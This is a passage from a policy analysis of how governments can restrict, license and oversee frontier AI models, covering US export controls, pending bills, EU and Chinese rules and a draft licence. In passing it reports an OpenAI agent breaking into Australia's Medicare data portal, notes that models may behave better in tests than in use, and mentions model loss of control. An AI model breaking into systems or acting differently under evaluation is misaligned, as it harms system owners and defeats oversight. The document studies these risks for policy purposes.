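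### The terms of return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June attached terms to the models' return. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In the letter, as quoted by Frenkel and Swanson, Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if Anthropic doesn't keep its commitments. Sobhan adds that the department could also reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed.

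Anthropic formally holds no licence, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying the models no longer need one. But the letter works much like a conditional approval, with a reporting duty and very broad retained jurisdiction. The first commitment has no measure or deadline, so Commerce and Anthropic could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had met it. The commitment on future models gives officials some influence over products not yet built.

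Anthropic separately promised to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with computing power to test them. It also asked for binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer, as one would expect from a company that has accepted terms its rivals have not.

### Objections in Congress and abroad

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They understood that he had relied on a rule about exports for military-intelligence use and had issued an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on one company by writing to it. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what facts the decision was based on, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what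 it would take to lift the controls. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and, if so, why Commerce had not restricted them.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) objects more broadly that officials acted without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that restricting the models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it warns that officials could in future favour a company that had pleased the president, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics, and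 outsiders might never find out.

Some European lawmakers worried instead that Washington could cut off a service that Europeans relied on. An American regulator weighing D against H has little reason to count users in Europe.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

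The executive order provides for early access by officials and help in choosing partners. It does not mention officials deciding when the public may have a model, yet that is roughly what happened. Officials issued no order that could be appealed and gave no written reasons.

The Center for American Progress thinks the treatment of Anthropic served as an implicit threat. The timing supports this, since OpenAI limited its release two weeks after the export controls began. But OpenAI was already talking to the government and might have agreed anyway, and a successful threat leaves little evidence. A delay of less than two weeks was also a small drawback if officials used the time to test the model properly, though outsiders can't tell whether they did.

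### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it had five original cosponsors. The bill would let developers release models without a licence and give the Commerce Secretary a power to intervene afterwards.

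The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

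The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

| | June export controls | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
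|---|---|---|
| Ground for acting | Foreign military-intelligence use, as members of Congress understood it | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Chance to fix the problem first | Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable | Required, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Duration | Until Commerce lifted them, after 18 days | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 at a time |
| Terms for lifting | Settled in talks with Anthropic | Stated in the order |
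| Evidence | Not published | Shown to the developer at a hearing |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, whereas under the Wells Fargo cap the burden was on the bank. This requirement and the need for a new finding at each renewal would make it harder for an order to drag on for years. But an order could also lapse while the danger remained if officials couldn't work out in 90 days what a complicated model was doing.

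The protection for developers is weaker than it first appears. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, would decide whether the Secretary had met the burden of proof. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A court could then consider only whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful, and the order would normally stay in force during the review. The whole Fable episode could have begun and ended under one provisional order, without review by a judge.

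Even so, Anthropic would have been better off under the bill. The order would have had to describe the dangerous conduct, any fix that would remove the danger, and the conditions for lifting the restriction. The Secretary could also have limited the restriction to certain users or tasks, and would have had 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

Another clause would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. However, Commerce could argue that it imposed export controls for a different reason, such as the risk of foreign military use. Courts would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

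The bill would also require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the government and able to see unredacted records. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. If new information or an unexpected capability overturned an earlier favourable assessment, the verifier would have seven days to report it. This reporting duty is a kind of reopener that can cover capabilities nobody foresaw, provided the verifier notices them.

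An emergency order would cover modified versions of a model as well as the original. It would bind people who knowingly act in concert with the developer, but probably not a stranger who had downloaded the parameters months earlier. The bill partly addresses this by counting the release of a model's parameters as a "substantial modification". Developers would have to publish a new risk report by the time they deploy a substantially modified model, which is the last point at which anyone can stop the release.

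### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had also signed the letter, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The government's response would depend on how severe the incident was.

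The two bills would partly complement each other. An emergency order is useless if the developer can't carry it out, and many copies of a system running on different companies' computers may be hard to stop. The bill also requires developers to preserve records of an incident, which would help investigators find the cause. But if the duty applies literally to open-weight models, few developers could meet it. They would have to keep such models to themselves or release weaker ones, which would hurt researchers who need to examine a model's parameters.

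The bills would also give similar powers to two departments. Congress would need to decide which one a developer must obey if Commerce restricts a model to certain users while Homeland Security orders a complete shutdown.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The bills will die if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

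### What the developers propose

Anthropic thinks the Fable dispute escalated partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promises to begin deploying defences against bypasses in the most severe class as soon as it confirms their severity.

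A government could use such a scale to trigger a reopener. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same work. An official might have disputed that score, and Anthropic can hardly be the final judge of its own product, but the scale would have narrowed their disagreement.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI is supposed to have adequate safeguards before releasing it. The company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is commercially understandable, but it makes the commitment weaker when competition is strong.

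California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

### Reporting duties in the states

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general limit of 72 hours. Illinois has added its own reporting duty in SB 315.

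California and New York can fine a developer for not reporting, but neither state's law lets it suspend the model. A state that learns of a problem therefore has to persuade someone else to act.

The FRONTIER Act would override much of this by barring states from imposing their own duties on developers to report incidents, publish risk information or undergo audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names all three state laws as targets of this ban. Developers would deal with one set of rules instead of several. But a second agency with its own information can expose a misleading report, as the Cruise case showed. The bill keeps some of that benefit by letting state attorneys general receive federal reports and sue over violations.

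### The European Union and China

The EU can openly order the most drastic remedy. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents without undue delay.

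The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can then ask the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum is €900 million, compared with $1 million in California.

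The Act also provides a more formal version of the deal Anthropic made with Commerce. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can issue a decision that makes the offer binding and closes the case, so both sides know which promises are legally enforceable.

These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them. Some models would also be much easier to restrict than others. The Commission can order an open-weight model off the market, and European companies would probably stop offering it, but people who had already downloaded it could keep running it. The Act also can't make an American developer continue serving Europe after the US government tells it to stop.

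Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, most public chatbots must complete this process before launch, and regulators had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Providers that find illegal content must also stop generating it, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report to the authorities, who can suspend a service for serious violations.

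China's system gives regulators strong leverage over hosted services within the country, because a company can't launch one until officials are satisfied. It is less useful as an example for safety regulation elsewhere, since much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules also exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese developer's open-weight model can therefore spread abroad, where Chinese regulators won't check how people use it.

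### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

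None of these reporting rules would clearly have got the news to the Australian government. California counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and its reports go to a state office. The European rules send reports to authorities in Europe. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal data they hold, but they can't report a break-in they haven't noticed.

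The FRONTIER Act's definition has no injury requirement, so the breach might have counted as a loss of control. Even then, OpenAI would have reported it to the Commerce Department, which might have had diplomatic or commercial reasons to delay. A duty to notify whoever runs the affected system would be simpler and faster, and the operator could tell its own government.

California's 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which can be very late if the developer rarely examines what its agents have been doing. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough and that governments need mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and more information about models that companies use internally. The Medicare case supports Arnold on all of these, but even a mandatory report would have to reach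 the country where the harm occurred.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, before the export controls, Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department refused any such restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts federal business with the company. Anthropic sued, calling the designation retaliation.

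The courts have issued conflicting rulings because the department made two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

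A company can prove retaliation in one court and still be under a similar penalty that it is challenging in another, because officials with overlapping powers need only one of them to survive in court. Anthropic's litigation took more than six months, much longer than a developer can comfortably wait while competitors release new models every few weeks. Anthropic could afford to fight, but a smaller firm would probably have given in.

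The dispute doesn't prove that the export controls were retaliatory as well. Commerce is a different department, it had a specific report from Amazon, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. But it gave no reasons at the time, so Anthropic's other dispute with the government made an innocent explanation harder to believe. Written findings would have protected both Commerce's credibility and Anthropic's rights. The FRONTIER Act would require such findings for an emergency order, but its exclusivity clause probably would not cover a purchasing decision like the Pentagon's.

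The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was itself a security risk. But a safety regulator wants developers to have that ability so that they can install a new filter or shut a model down. One department may therefore have grounds to exclude a developer for building controls that another department requires.

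## Writing a conditional licence for a general-purpose AI model

Congress could settle many of these disputes by creating a licence for the most capable models that specifies which controls a developer must keep and who may order the developer to use them. In one way this would be easier than licensing aircraft, because the developer of a hosted model can install a filter for every user at once, whereas airlines must make an FAA-ordered repair one plane at a time.

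In other ways, licensing a model would be harder. A drug's molecule stays the same while it is on sale, but a developer may retrain a model or give it new tools every few weeks. Most drugs reach patients through a doctor, whereas anyone with an account can try a model on anything, so customers keep finding uses the developer never planned. Open-weight models would be harder still to license, because a downloaded model doesn't run out like pills or wear out like an aircraft, and whoever has it can copy it for almost nothing.

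### An FDA for AI

Proposals to license AI models multiplied in 2023. At a congressional hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the industry, suggested an agency like the FDA. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that his company supported licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences conditional on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said in 2026 that the White House was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must be. But the order that President Trump signed in June was voluntary.

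In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the comparison with drugs works. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, and argue that each part strengthens the other. An agency can dictate how a company runs its tests because the company needs the results to win approval. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge the next one.

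Their first doubt is about how to define the product. A drug regulator can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But developers and customers can change what a model is able to do by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or by building software that lets it use other programs. An agency would struggle to decide when a modified model is a new one, and an accident with one version may reveal little about another.

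Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can measure the risks well enough. The FDA knows that drugs can damage the liver, and it can test for the damage and estimate how often it will happen. With AI, regulators often can't assign probabilities to the harms they have thought of, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Testers who try to make a model misbehave can miss important cases, just as officials who ran financial stress tests before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Some models may also behave better in tests than they do in use.

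Finally, an AI model's risks can spread even if an agency refuses to approve it. Someone could steal the model or build a similar one in a country with weaker rules, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs.

Defining the product is easier for a hosted model, because the developer decides which version each customer gets and can record which one was involved in an accident. The uncertainty about harm is a strong reason not to rely on pre-release tests, but it makes conditions that continue after release more valuable. A national licence can't do much about models built abroad.

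Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 with little more than the power to inspect products and remove them from sale, and took most of a century to develop. They add that learning gradually is dangerous if the worst harm comes early.

### Borrowing from aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* answers some of these doubts with a process modelled on the FAA's certification of aircraft. The process would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Before training began, the developer would predict the model's abilities at several points during training, with a range for each. Overestimating them would oblige the developer to pay for unnecessary security, and underestimating them could lead the agency to pause the training, so the developer would have a reason to be accurate.

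During training, the agency and the developer would agree on the requirements the model must meet and how to test it. They could add special requirements for unusual features, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. The agency would then repeat a sample of the developer's tests, preferably without revealing which ones. Developers might cheat, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions mainly in laboratory tests.

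The approval would cover one model in a stated setting, such as a public hosted service, and make any other deployment illegal. This is a reasonable way to define the product, but it deals less well with unknown harms. *Certified Safe* gives the rating "deep" to the challenges of writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets each one.

It raises less concern about small firms, because few companies can afford to train a model large enough to need a licence. But it also cites a forecast that the cost of matching the abilities of a model at the threshold will fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the agency lowers the threshold to keep up, many small firms will need licences, and if it doesn't, dangerous models will escape licensing. Older and larger firms also tend to get through product approval faster, so a licence requirement could entrench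 them.

One remedy is to make most conditions depend on how many people use the model. A regulator can withdraw a product with a thousand users without much disruption, so the regulator has less need for expiry dates and growth caps. Developers of all sizes should still have to test for any ability that would let a single user kill a great many people, and public money should help small developers pay for these tests.

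The agency would also need people who understand the tests. About 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in AI work for the government, according to *Certified Safe*, whereas the FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, pilots and other experts. An AI agency could start with far fewer staff because few models would need review at once. But the government would have to do the checking itself at first, because no independent market for checking models exists yet, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal from an advocacy group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's plan for federal rules leaves the measurements, thresholds and assessors largely unspecified.

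### Licensing models, uses or companies

Some critics would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects mandatory vetting to add little security while harming innovation and competition. If a hospital uses a model to read scans, health regulators can examine that use without delaying other uses of the model.

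This works well when a known organisation chooses the use and has something to lose. It does much less to stop a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, because the criminal is already breaking the law and may be impossible to find. The developer, however, can block the technique for every user at once.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would avoid arguments about whether a retrained model is a new product. It also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as preventing theft. But an agency also needs to know which version of a model it is restricting. The draft below therefore places duties on the company and grants permission for a specific version of the model.

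The licence described here covers only a model's release. As Lawfare explains, a government could instead require one licence before development begins and impose conditions from then on. That would help with model theft and with models that companies use only internally, but it would involve the agency in far more of the developer's research.

### Speech and the need for a new law

Congress would have to create the licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that courts now expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. They find no existing agency with clear authority to restrict models generally. A May 2026 Lawfare discussion with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, covered why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting.

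The agency would also need to act faster than ordinary rulemaking allows. For a major rule, White House review can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second review 90 more. That comes to seven or eight months, not counting drafting. Individual licences would help because an agency can change them by order. Congress could also exempt urgent testing standards from some of the usual steps.

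The constitutional objection is that requiring a licence to release a model may amount to licensing speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and the text that people create with models. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which they compare to instructions that only a machine reads. The Supreme Court hasn't decided these questions, so they advise lawmakers to assume strong protection.

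If courts treat the licence as a restraint on speech, the agency would have to apply clear standards, decide promptly, allow review by a court, and bear the burden of justifying any refusal. It might avoid these requirements if its tests ignored what a model expresses. But a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon concerns content, and a court might require the restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Mark and Scher think preventing a biological attack could meet that standard, but that courts may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

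One of the most useful features of earlier approvals was that the company bore the burden of proof. LightSquared and Wells Fargo had to prove that they deserved release from a restriction, so delay hurt them. An AI developer may be entitled to the opposite arrangement, in which the agency must justify the restriction. As a compromise, the draft licence requires the developer to supply the evidence and obey urgent orders at once, but the agency must soon defend those orders before a judge.

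### A draft licence

The draft is for a hosted model. All its numbers are illustrative.

> 1. *Approval.* The developer may offer this version of the model to the public as a hosted service, with the tools and safeguards listed in the schedule. It must get separate consent before publishing the weights or selling the model for controlling weapons, power stations or medical equipment.

These limits, like those on Circle's trust bank, apply to decisions the licence holder makes itself. The licence should not also list permitted uses, because customers would ignore the list, much as doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

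> 2. *Changes and discoveries.* The developer must give 30 days' notice before it releases a retrained version, adds a new kind of tool or weakens a safeguard. If tests show a dangerous new ability, it must wait for consent. It need not give notice of changes covered by an approved test plan, and it may strengthen safeguards at any time. It must report any dangerous ability or use within two days of discovering it.

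The FDA's advance approval of changes to medical devices is the best support for the test plan. Kalshi's sports contracts show the risk of always letting developers proceed after giving notice. The developer should also rerun the main safety tests on versions that customers fine-tune through its service.

> 3. *Reopeners.* If an independent tester confirms that the model gives a novice substantial help with a listed catastrophic act, the developer must block that help within 24 hours while the agency reviews the terms. If the model's abilities or uses differ from the developer's forecast by more than 20 per cent, the developer must explain the difference within 14 days.

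The limit on failed Starlink satellites supports an automatic consequence that doesn't affect existing customers. To avoid a dispute as long as Ligado's, in which experts couldn't agree on how to measure interference, the agency would have to define "substantial help" before release. It shouldn't leave the definition to developers. ARI says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The penalty for missing the forecast is mild because false alarms will be common.

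> 4. *Expiry.* The developer may add customers for 18 months. If the agency does not renew the approval, the developer may then serve only existing customers for six more months. If the developer applies for renewal at least four months before the 18 months end, the approval continues until the agency decides.

*Certified Safe* argues that regular renewal is unnecessary because the technology moves so fast. Many models will be obsolete within 18 months, and their developers won't bother to apply. The renewal clause is for the few that hospitals, banks and other software companies have built into their products. The HeartSheet case supports the clause, because the treatment left the market without anyone having to prove it harmful. Translarna's ten years of conditional approval show that a renewal date can have little effect when officials keep waiting for better evidence.

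> 5. *Studies.* Before release, the developer must set aside money for an independent laboratory to measure how much the model helps novices with dangerous tasks, compared with tools they already have. The laboratory must also study a random sample of what customers do with the model. It must report to the agency within six months. If the developer delays the work, the developer may not add customers until the agency receives the report.

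The developer must pay before release because cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials were already under way at approval tended to get a final decision sooner. Makena is a warning, and it is not an isolated case. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up work. An independent laboratory has less reason to stall than a company that fears the result, though it still depends on the developer for access.

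> 6. *Incidents.* The developer must tell the agency and the owner of any affected system within 24 hours of receiving a credible report that the model was involved in a death, serious injury, break-in or loss of control. It must keep full logs for 90 days and hand over those relevant to the incident. Within three days, a named official must order a remedy or record a reason for waiting.

The licence should require complete logs instead of a summary because of what happened with Cruise, and it should name an official because of what happened with Silicon Valley Bank. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development and deployment, but they can do this only if the records exist. Because people tell models about their illnesses and marriages, thieves and governments would want 90 days of logs. The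 agency should therefore get only the records of the incident, and a court should have to approve any broader request.

> 7. *Growth cap.* If the developer leaves a serious fault unfixed for 30 days, the agency may stop it from adding customers or entering a new field, such as medicine. The cap ends after 90 days unless the agency gives new reasons.

Boeing's production limit supports using a cap that the agency can relax in steps. Wells Fargo's asset cap shows that a cap can last for years without protecting existing customers. A cap also does not protect against harm that a single user could cause.

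> 8. *Suspension and appeal.* The agency must choose the narrowest order that will deal with the danger, from blocking one task to suspending the whole service. It must give written reasons, and the order takes effect at once. If the developer appeals, a judge must hear the case within ten days, and the agency must prove its case. The order ends after 30 days unless a judge extends it. The developer must be able to restrict access for particular groups of customers, and must keep an earlier approved version ready to run.

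California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is a good model for a narrow order. The 737 MAX shows the risk of preferring mild measures. The last sentence of the clause would have made the Fable shutdown less drastic, because Anthropic could have cut off only the users the government was worried about.

> 9. *Reserved power.* If a serious danger falls outside the other clauses, the agency may add a temporary term for up to 60 days. It must impose the same term on every licensed model with the same ability and publish its evidence, except for details that would help an attacker. The developer may appeal the term in the same way as a suspension. The agency must hold a full hearing before adding a permanent term.

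The FAA's quick grounding of the 787 is an argument for this kind of power, but the FCC chairman's remarks about Jimmy Kimmel show how easily an official can use a broad power without issuing an order.

### Ten million users in month five

Suppose ten million people rely on a model approved on these terms. In the fifth month, some users discover that it can take control of a widely used system that runs ventilation and door locks in office buildings. Most are engineers fixing their own buildings, but a few start interfering with other people's. These dates and figures are also illustrative.

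| Day | What happens | Clause |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Users post the method online | None |
| 2 | The developer's staff notice it | Discoveries (2): they have two days to report it |
| 4 | The developer tells the agency | Discoveries (2) |
| 5 | A stranger shuts off a building's ventilation, and the owner complains | Incidents (6): the developer has 24 hours to report it |
| 6 | The developer reports the incident, and the agency orders it to block the task | Incidents (6) and suspension (8) |
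| 7 | The block is working | Suspension (8) |
| 16 | Last day for a hearing, if the developer appealed on day 6 | Appeal (8) |
| 36 | The order ends unless a judge has extended it | Suspension (8) |

The automatic block for catastrophic acts doesn't apply, because nobody put building controls on the list. The forecast might eventually have revealed the change in use, but the developer would have had 14 days to explain it. The duty to report discoveries matters most here, and a responsible developer would block the method on day 2 without waiting for an order.

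The narrow order costs users much less than suspending the whole service. If each of the model's 10 million users would lose $5 a day without it, a suspension would cost them $50 million a day. If 20,000 engineers have a legitimate use for the blocked task and each loses the same $5, the narrow order costs them $100,000 a day. The agency can therefore act on fairly weak evidence and correct a mistake later.

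The licence can't undo what happened before day 7 or make people forget the method. Users may find a way around the block, and the earlier version the developer kept ready may have the same ability. The agency could then switch off the model's access to outside systems, which would hurt customers much more. Only the manufacturer of the building controls can repair the underlying weakness, and the manufacturer doesn't hold the licence. The developer should warn the manufacturer on day 2, but the draft doesn't require this because its incident clause covers only owners of systems already affected. A better draft would add the makers of vulnerable products.

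### An order against a disfavoured company

Suppose the head of the agency dislikes how a company's model answers questions about the president. The head cites a danger to public order and uses the reserved power to bar the model from discussing elections.

The order takes effect on day 0. The agency has to publish its evidence and impose the same term on every licensed model with the same ability, which gives rivals that might have welcomed a restriction on one competitor a reason to object. If the company appeals at once, a judge hears the case by day 10, and the agency has to prove the danger. An order about political speech would almost certainly fail. Even if the judge does nothing, the term ends on day 60.

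But the company might lose customers in those ten days. An official could also describe the "ability" so narrowly that only one model has it, or keep the important evidence secret, citing national security. A clever official would only hint that the next model might face a long review, without issuing an order.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects an FDA for AI to punish politically disfavoured companies, and thinks the danger is greater because people use AI to create expressive content. This is probably the best argument against a licence. A company with several models awaiting approval has good reason to please its regulator, as Carpenter and Ezell observe of drug companies, but it may try to do so in ways that have nothing to do with safety.

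Other safeguards would help a little. A board with members from both parties could vote publicly on approvals and renewals, and officials could be required to publish a record of every request they make to a developer. Reviews need deadlines that a court can enforce. ARI wants penalties free of "political whims" and a clearly defined procedure for restricting models, which the draft tries to supply.

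But refusing to create a licence doesn't remove the danger. Officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without one. A licence would improve on that if Congress made it the only way to restrict a model for safety reasons. If officials kept all their other powers, it would mostly give them another way to apply pressure.

### The same ability after download

Suppose instead that the developer had published the weights under a similar approval, and people had downloaded them 400,000 times (again an illustrative figure) before anyone discovered the trick with building controls.

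The developer has no logs from other people's computers, so it may learn of the problem only from the news. If it reports on day 4 and the agency acts on day 6, the developer can stop offering the download by day 7 and publish a safer version, which some users will install. The agency might persuade websites to remove other copies, but the licence doesn't bind those websites. Anyone who wants the dangerous ability can keep the old version, and can often remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

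Expiry, growth caps and suspension can stop the developer from distributing more copies, which may keep the model away from casual users, but they can't switch off existing copies. From day 4 onwards, the useful work is to warn building owners, repair the controls and prosecute people who attack them. A government that allows open release should therefore pay for these defences in advance.

### Conditions before open release

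For open weights, most of the protection has to come before the download. An additional clause might read as follows, again with illustrative numbers:

> *Open weights.* Before publishing the weights, the developer must test the model with its safeguards removed and after fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks. It must then offer the model only as a hosted service for 90 days, and give the weights to 20 outside research groups for another 30 days. After that, it may publish the weights unless the agency proves to a judge that release would create a serious new danger.

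Removing the safeguards during testing matters because some users will remove them. *Certified Safe* also suggests that testers consider fine-tuning a model if the developer plans an open release. The hosted period lets ordinary customers look for unexpected uses while the developer can still block them. The research groups can then examine what can't be seen through a hosted service.

Staged release has a mixed history. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. It released the full version after reporting no strong evidence of misuse, but two recent graduates had already announced their own copy. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. The stage that gives outside groups access would therefore need strict security, or those groups would have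 to work on the developer's computers.

Four months would also have been too short to catch the building controls, which users discovered in the fifth month. A longer wait would catch more surprises, but it would also delay people who need the model. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study how it works, and small firms can adapt it without asking a larger competitor for access. No government can cut off a foreign user's copy the way Washington cut off foreign users' access to Fable.

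Let r be the chance that the model has a serious hidden danger, s the chance that waiting reveals it, H the harm that this would prevent, b the benefit of open release each month, and m the number of months. Waiting is worthwhile if

rsH > bm

Suppose r is 2 per cent, s is 50 per cent and m is 4. To justify the wait, the harm must outweigh 400 months of benefit, or about 33 years. If r is 10 per cent, it must outweigh only 80 months. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a long wait makes sense for a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, and not for one whose worst likely use is writing spam.

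H also depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable open-weight model is available from any country, including China, delaying another prevents very little. The agency should therefore exempt models that add no dangerous ability to those already in circulation, which would also spare most small developers the wait. For a model that does add one, the delay may give the owners of vulnerable systems four months to prepare, unless someone abroad releases an equally capable model first.
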